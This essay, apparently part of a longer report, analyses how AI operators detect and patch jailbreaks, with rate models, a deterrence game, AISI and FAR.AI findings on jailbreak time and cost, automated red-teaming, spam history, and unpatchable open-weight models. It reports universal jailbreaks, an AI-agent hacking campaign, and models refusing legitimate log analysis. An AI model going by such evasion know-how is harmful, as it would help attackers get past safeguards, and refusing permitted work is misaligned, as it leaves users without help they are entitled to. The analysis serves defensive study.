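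In the baseline example, new holes appear at an average rate of 0.8 per unit of time. The operator takes four units on average to discover each hole, a rate of 0.25. Discovered holes then queue for repair. The operator can repair one hole per unit, but needs 0.8 of that capacity to keep up with new arrivals. This leaves an effective patching rate of 0.2, so the operator finishes patching a hole an average of five units after discovering it.

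Attackers find each hole on their own at a rate of 0.4, and every active attacker attracts others at a rate of 0.4. Each attacker exploits the hole and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so the number of active attackers grows at a rate of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

Write k for this growth rate, d for discovery and p for effective patching. Let a be the rate at which attackers arrive on their own and u the rate at which each one uses the hole. If d and p are both larger than k, the expected number of exploits before the patch is

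D = (a × u / k) × [(g − 1)/k − 1/d − 1/p], where g = dp / ((d − k)(p − k))

In the baseline, g is 10 and D is 34. Most of these exploits come from attackers attracting others. If attackers only arrived on their own, the formula would give about 2.4.

Cosandal and colleagues then double the capabilities of both sides as a simple model of how AI might affect them. Attackers arrive and attract others twice as fast, and the operator discovers and repairs holes twice as fast.

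| | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the attacking crowd | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average time a hole stays open | 9 | 2.8 |
| Expected exploits per hole | 34 | No bound |

The operator's capacity rises from 1 to 2 while new holes still take up 0.8, so effective patching improves sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2. But discovery only doubles, to 0.50, and the crowd now grows at 0.55, so the expected number of exploits has no upper bound, even though the average hole stays open for less than a third as long as before.

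This happens because the operator takes a very long time to discover a few of the holes. In the doubled case, only about one hole in 13,000 is still open after 20 units of time, but by then it has been exploited about 40,000 times on average, or about three times for each of the 13,000 holes. Only about one hole in 280 million is still open after 40 units, but by then its expected number of exploits is about 2.4 billion, or more than eight for each of the 280 million. The longer the delay, the more these rare cases add to the average.

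The average number of exploits per hole is finite only if the slower of the operator's two steps outpaces the crowd's growth. If discovery is slower than that growth, even instant patching leaves the average unbounded. Cosandal and colleagues prove that if discovery and repair capacity have a fixed sum, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. For the doubled operator, this means moving capacity from patching to discovery until both rates are 0.85. The formula then gives about 3.8 exploits per hole, far fewer than the original 34. So in this example, doubling both sides does damage only because the operator has put too much of its capacity into patching.

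### How far the model applies to filters

The numbers in the example are illustrative, and the simulations check the algebra, not the behaviour of real attackers. The result also depends on which rates AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues did not change how often new holes arrive or how often each attacker uses them. If those rates doubled too, everything in the model would happen twice as fast, and the total would still be 34.

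An attacker in the model leaves after one exploit, but someone who finds a spelling that beats a chat filter will probably keep using it. The model also assumes an unlimited supply of attackers. Cosandal and colleagues also give a version in which a hole attracts fewer new attackers over time. The expected total is then always finite, however slow the operator is, though it can still be large.

Perhaps the most important assumption for a filter is that the operator's chance of discovering a hole doesn't depend on how many people use the hole. On a social network, a popular evasion eventually reaches someone who complains. Such complaints would cut short the long-lived, heavily used holes that make the average unbounded. Jailbreaks fit the assumption better because people use them in private conversations with a model, where no bystander sees the result.

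### How long experts need to break a model

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the first interval by having experts attack the safeguards of leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to forbidden biological questions. Finding one took ten minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known method worked, and over seven hours on the later one, where they had to develop a new method. The effort rose about fortyfold, but the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

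This is real progress, but it comes from one pair of systems and one subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives an example from AISI's testing in which getting past the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences. Greater general ability seems to contribute little. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

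Even seven hours is short compared with the one to ten days that Anthropic often needed in 2025 to adjust its classifiers. If both figures applied to one system, an expert who started again after every fix could have a working jailbreak most of the time. Few people have that expertise, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. But a novice who can copy an expert's jailbreak doesn't have to find one, which is why the second interval matters so much.

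By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the model's release in July 2026. Its testers developed some of them within hours, and the jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used software tools. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

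These results show that in mid-2026 skilled testers could still break a leading model in less time than a patch usually takes. They aren't directly comparable with the earlier rise from ten minutes to seven hours, because those figures concerned biology.

Anthropic's results for Fable 5 look better. Before the June launch, outside bounty hunters spent over 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, such testers would probably need at least about 330 hours on average to find one. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test of the model, so an hour of its experts' work may have been worth many of the bounty hunters' hours. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough to find that it can detect them before anyone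 uses them on a large scale.

### First success and reliable success

These times are for universal jailbreaks, and the first narrower jailbreak usually comes much sooner. The Amazon report and the disputed jailbreak that SecurityWeek covered suggest that people got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, even though 1,000 hours of testing had produced no broad jailbreak.

Anthropic's earlier public challenge showed the same gap between getting an answer to one question and getting answers to all eight. The time to a first success is the right measure for an operator worried about a single rude message, but the time to a broad and reliable jailbreak is more informative when the concern is a weapons project that needs dozens of answers.

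However, "broad" has no agreed definition. In an earlier bounty for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that consistently bypasses the safeguards across many topics. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as hacking. A jailbreak that worked very well on hacking but on nothing else would meet FAR.AI's definition but not Anthropic's. If search time increases from one model to another, the increase may come partly from a stricter definition.

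### When AI systems search for holes

AI systems can now do much of this searching. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI runs such searches on its own models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics chip time to look for universal jailbreaks, about a month's work for a thousand chips. It also says the search would continue after release. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, which suggests that the automated search had missed some important ones.

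*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by FAR.AI in July 2026, measures how much an automated search for jailbreaks would cost an attacker. The search uses a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak methods into many new attacks. The researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every domain tested, cost $58, and finding a jailbreak for hacking alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, and the researchers estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

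The result for GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI's success within hours seem to conflict because the two tests measured different things. The toolkit recombined popular methods, while AISI's experts could study the system and invent attacks for it. OpenAI had also blocked the attacks AISI reported before the model came out. FAR.AI found that for some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as it assumed in its headline figures.

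*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found a similar gap between fixed disguises and attacks that adapt. It used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims. The two models resisted most attacks, including almost all fixed disguises. Most successful attacks used each failure to improve the next attempt.

### When AI systems also strengthen the defence

The same kind of search can supply training examples for a defence. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which learns by repeatedly attacking models, and OpenAI then trains its models to resist those attacks. This replaces much of the work of waiting for an evasion and patching it.

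According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retests old jailbreaks to make sure its defences still cover them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large gain against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. The share of attempts resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell about eighteenfold.

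Some of this improvement may be specific to the attackers that OpenAI used. GPT-Red helped train Astra and also supplied the prompt-injection tests. The system card's fixed jailbreak tests used attacks designed to beat older GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, half the prompts in those tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. Astra also did better than earlier models on a harder test, in which other attackers kept out of training could adapt over a conversation and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. This is good evidence that automated training can protect against unfamiliar attacks, at least ones that OpenAI could build itself.

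### Which intervals automation shortens

Automation helps both sides find evasions faster, but the operator can search before release and fix the evasions it finds before they spread. Attackers can still keep searching after release, when the operator has already committed to a defence.

For an attacker with enough computing power, the spreading interval can almost disappear. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and carry out attacks on newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print management program. The agents first took control of a real system in less than four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. The attacker didn't have to recruit other people or post the method where a defender might read it.

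A search that sends hundreds of thousands of prompts leaves traces that could help the operator notice it. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that no single request would reveal. An attacker can spread the search over many accounts, but that costs more and gives the company more chances to catch one.

Automation may shorten the repair interval least. OpenAI has a rapid-response team available around the clock, and software can generate new training examples quickly, but somebody still has to check that the change works and doesn't block too much. An operator in a hurry can block more and correct the mistakes later. OpenAI's hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for its earlier models, and the company acknowledges they inconvenience legitimate users.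 AI agents can write repairs, but in the experiments with ordinary software many of their repairs failed or left other attacks working.

An attacker can also avoid the operator that adapts fastest and target another one. Someone who gave up on Fable 5 in July could have spent $58 breaking Grok 4.5 instead, and no patch to Fable 5 would have prevented that.

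## Can a filter be stable while holes remain?

When an attacker gives up on one model and breaks an easier one, the first model's holes remain, but its operator has one fewer attacker to worry about. An operator can deter attackers this way without finding every hole, as long as the likely gain from finding one doesn't justify the search.

### A game between a defender and an attacker

Majumdar and Chavan, who proved the coverage theorem, also model deterrence as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. The defender puts resources into *discovery*, finding a hole before the attacker does, and *repair*, ending an attack that has succeeded. The attacker sees how good the defender is at both and then decides how hard to search.

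The two sides then race to find the hole. Write m for the defender's discovery rate and μ for its repair rate. An attacker who buys a units of effort finds the hole at a rate of ra, and so wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). The hole then stays usable for 1/μ units of time on average, and each unit of time is worth v to the attacker. If a unit of effort costs c, the attacker's expected profit is

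(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The first small amount of effort is the most productive, earning about vr/(mμ) per unit. If even that is no more than c, searching never pays. The attacker therefore stays away when

mμ ≥ vr/c

In the paper's example, r and c are 1 and v is 4, so the product of the two rates has to reach 4 to end the attacks. If both of the defender's rates are 1, the product is only 1. The attacker then spends 1 on a unit of effort, wins the race half the time and earns 2 on average. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one would end the attacks.

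Whether the defender should pay for that depends on the price, which is the cost of raising a rate by one. In the example, the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that the attacker can use the hole. The table applies the paper's formulas to five pairs of prices. The total is the defender's spending plus its expected loss.

| Price of discovery | Price of repair | Best discovery rate | Best repair rate | Chance that an attack succeeds | Average time to repair | Total cost |
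|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 1.78 | 1 | 33% | 1 | 3.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.65 | 36% | 0.61 | 3.03 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.61 | 3.03 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | None needed | 1.50 |

When discovery and repair are both expensive, the defender improves neither and tolerates the attacks. At other prices it improves one or both. A defender that improves both may still tolerate some attacks. At the prices in the fourth row, doing so costs 3.03, while full deterrence would cost 3.43. Deterrence becomes the cheapest choice once discovery costs 1 or less, or repair costs 0.25 or less.

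Between the second row and the fourth, the price of repair falls from 8 to 2. Successful attacks become 39% shorter but happen just as often, because the defender responds to cheaper repair by spending less on discovery. If it had kept its discovery rate at 1.78 while repairing faster, the chance of a successful attack would have fallen to about 15%. So faster repair can make successful attacks rarer, but a defender that minimises its total cost may save money instead.

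The numbers are illustrative, and real attackers don't know the defender's rates. Their motives also differ, so a given level of defence will deter some and not others. A bored teenager may give up after ten minutes, while someone who can sell a jailbreak may search for months. If AI makes each unit of search ten times as productive, the threshold for the product of the two rates also rises tenfold, so each rate has to rise by a factor of about 3.2 if both rise equally.

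### Thirty years of spam

Email spam is the longest-running contest of this kind, and most spammers do it to make money. Microsoft trained its first spam filters on email that twenty users had sorted by hand, then left the filters unchanged for many months. Words like "free" and "money" were reliable signs of spam until spammers learned to avoid them and to pad their messages with innocent words. By 2007, more than 100,000 volunteers a day were labelling messages for Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, so that its filters could keep up with spammers.

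Spammers dropped tricks that stopped working. In 2003 about 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters with codes that email programs turn back into ordinary text. The trick was easy to detect, and by 2004 it had practically disappeared. Over the same period another trick, splitting words with invisible code, rose from 7% of spam to 15% because it came in many forms, some of them hard to detect.

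Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Their spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 for each word added to disguise it, so a message that needed more than about twenty extra words wasn't worth disguising. The filter used *naive Bayes*, a simple method that adds up the evidence from each word. On a collection with 481 spam messages, it missed 94 before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A second filter, which calculated what such a spammer would do, missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second one 164. The second filter had the advantage of knowing the spammer's scoring exactly.

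When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, the results never settled but alternated between two levels. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, and the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then stopped using them, so the next version of the filter saw them mainly in legitimate mail and counted them as signs of it again. The spammer then went back to them. The results didn't get steadily worse, but the same hole reopened every other round. Because each new version learned only from the latest round, keeping older spam in the training data might have broken the cycle, though the researchers didn't test this.

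Real spammers may also have been rotating their tricks without getting better overall. In tests in the mid-2000s, filters did about as well on new spam as on old, but a filter trained on recent spam did much better than one whose training data was a few weeks out of date. We would expect both results from this kind of rotation.

### Did the filters win?

Google's engineers thought early on that a filter could be stable while holes remained. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor and Fingal (2007) called the fight against spam a "success story" for machine learning and noted that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders for lost mail.

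Spammers are still sending, however. According to the security company Kaspersky (2026), 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 was spam. Estimates in 2007 went as high as 80%, but the two figures come from different sources and may not be comparable. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Kumaran (2023) reported that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives Google's current figure as nearly 10 million a minute, which is about the same rate.

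If 15 billion is 99.9% of the total, about 15 million unwanted messages a day still get through. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, so that is roughly one message per user every five or six months. Many people would say they get more, and Google can't count spam that neither its software nor its users identify. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) also credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam than before. A filter that already caught 99.9% of the same messages could not have blocked 20% more, so the amount of spam, or what Google counts as spam, had presumably changed. Wen also warns that scammers usually adjust and return in a second wave during the holiday season.

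So the amount of spam that people see has become stable, but better analysis of message content is only part of the reason. Hotmail's researchers found that some techniques worked well on years of old mail, but spammers adapted within a week of their deployment. Email providers therefore also judged the sender, starting with the reputation of the sending computer. Spammers responded by renting hijacked home computers, at one point for $3 a month each.

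*Authentication* checks that a message comes from the domain it names, such as a company's web address. It prevents spammers from using someone else's domain, so a sender's good reputation becomes worth keeping. It doesn't stop spam by itself, and spammers were among the first to adopt one early system. After Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%, according to Kumaran.

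Since February 2024, Gmail has also required anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to its users to offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the limit at 0.3%, or 15 complaints per 5,000 messages, and recommends staying below 0.1%. Senders above the limit can't get help with delivery problems. Recipients can still complain about spam that was reworded to get past a content filter.

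Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* quotes Google's estimate that the new rules led to 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. That is about 0.7 billion a day, compared with the nearly 15 billion that Gmail blocks daily, and some of the missing messages probably came from honest senders who had since set up authentication. The rules also came seventeen years after Taylor and Fingal declared success, so they can't explain why the inbox was usable in 2007. Filters and the reputation of sending computers were already keeping out much of the spam by then.

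### Making spam unprofitable

Spam is cheap to send but doesn't earn much. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* quotes them as putting the price of sending spam at $20 to $50 per million emails.

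A filter that misses some spam can still make a campaign unprofitable. If a million emails cost $30 and each sale earns the spammer $30, the campaign needs one sale per million emails to break even. One recipient in 100,000 has to buy if the filter lets 10% through, but one in 1,000 has to buy if it lets 0.1% through. Few advertisements for fake watches sell at that rate. Fraud can survive a much stricter filter because a single victim may lose thousands of dollars.

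Another approach is to make the rest of the business more expensive. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced what spammers need to turn an email into money, studying three months of spam and making more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites. Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales* reports that payment was one of the main weak links. Replacing a bank is harder than rewording an email, which takes seconds, because the merchant has to persuade another bank to take its business.

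In slides on this research, Savage (2013) recommends intervening where switching would be most expensive for the spammer. Savage puts a spam-advertising programme's profit at 16.3% of revenue, so a rise of about a fifth in its costs would wipe out the profit. The business has also been quite concentrated. According to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), the world's email traffic fell by a third when one big spammer was shut down in 2009.

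No clean experiment separates these causes. The most plausible account is that filters reduced what a spammer could earn from each message, while reputation and authentication made it more expensive to start again after being blocked. Much spam must still be profitable, since spammers keep sending it, but people can tolerate the amount that gets through.

### Deciding which holes matter

An operator that accepts some holes needs a way of telling which ones it can accept. Anthropic's draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, is an attempt at one. It has four axes:

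- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- *Breadth* is how many different attacks or targets it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

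The first two axes roughly measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how little effort the attack takes, so the scale follows similar logic to the deterrence game. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be level 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

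So a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone patching it, because other tools now allow the same things. This is a sensible way to set priorities. But if every company measures its jailbreaks against what other companies' models already allow, one careless company can lower the severity ratings for all of them.

A shared scale for jailbreak severity would at least let companies and governments argue in the same terms. They had no such scale in June, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak was still in dispute two weeks after the government acted on it. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a rating system modelled on the one used for ordinary software flaws.

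### Vetting users and banning accounts

Some requests are dangerous only if the wrong person makes them. A company may hire *penetration testers* to break into its systems and report what they find, and these testers may ask a model for the same help a criminal would. A classifier that sees only the request can't tell the tester from the criminal. Anthropic calls such work high-risk dual use, where the risk depends on who is asking and under whose authority. It planned to block these requests in Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

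Vetting doesn't depend on recognising evasions, but it shuts out legitimate users who haven't been vetted. Willison quotes a team that was investigating an attack by an AI agent and needed a model to analyse the logs. The leading commercial models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. Vetted access would have helped only if the team had obtained it before the emergency. Independent researchers and small firms may also find it harder than large companies to prove who they are, and vetted accounts are attractive targets for theft.

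Banning an account after misuse stops its owner from using any evasion, including those the operator hasn't discovered, until they get another account. If an account costs $20 and the operator bans it after 200 harmful requests, each request costs the attacker ten cents. Banning it after 20 requests raises that to a dollar. Identity checks would raise it further, but they exclude people without the right documents and require the operator to store sensitive data. A wrongful ban is also worse than a wrongly blocked request, because the user loses the whole service.

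An operator often has to look at many requests together to decide whom to ban, because an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. This conflicts with the privacy of business customers who pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid this conflict. The system, which entered public testing in November, looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

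### When one success is too many

A failure rate that is acceptable in a profanity filter might be intolerable in the safeguards on an AI model that could help someone kill thousands of people. If 1,000 people a year seriously tried to get such help and the safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, the rate Gmail reports for spam, the chance of at least one success each year would be 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the safeguards would have to stop all but about one in 100,000 people.

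Someone who gets past the filter still needs materials, equipment and the skill to follow the instructions. If only one in 1,000 of those people could carry out an attack, the yearly risk of an attack with the 99.9% filter would be about 0.1%. The tolerable amount of leakage therefore depends heavily on barriers that the AI company doesn't control and can't easily measure.

Deterrence also works less well here. In the game, fast repair discourages attackers because they profit only while the hole stays open. Someone who needs a single success gains the same amount, B, however soon the operator repairs the hole afterwards. Replacing v/μ with B in the profit formula changes the condition for deterrence to

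m ≥ Br/c

The repair rate no longer matters, only whether a hole is discovered before the attack. Majumdar and Chavan make the related point that learning from an incident can prevent a repetition but not the initial harm. And someone who wants to cause a catastrophe may value success so highly that no realistic amount of time or money spent searching would deter them.

Fast repair still helps against long projects, such as the weeks of questions that Anthropic assumes an amateur weapon-maker would need to ask.

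### Models that nobody can patch

All of this assumes that the operator runs the model, which isn't true once people have downloaded its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* contrasts these models with hosted services like ChatGPT, where every request goes through the company's computers. The company can filter those requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, but it can't do any of this with downloaded copies.

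In the deterrence game, this amounts to a repair rate of zero, so the product mμ is also zero however much the developer spends on discovery. An attacker who finds a way past the safeguards can use it for as long as the copy exists.

People can run downloadable models without supervision. This mattered less when those models were much weaker than hosted ones, but in July Willison (2026) wrote that one of them, Kimi K3, could stand "toe-to-toe" with the leading proprietary models. The largest need expensive hardware, which keeps out some casual users. As downloadable models improve, jailbreaks of hosted models also matter less. If a free model will do a task for anyone, a person who jailbreaks Fable 5 to do it gains nothing new, and patching that jailbreak protects nobody.

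Before publishing a model, developers can try to make its safeguards hard to remove. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a 2026 essay on biological risks, describes research on model safeguards as still largely a cat-and-mouse game, with new attacks appearing as soon as new defences do. The developer can build defences into a published model only once, before release, while people who have the weights can keep trying new attacks for years.
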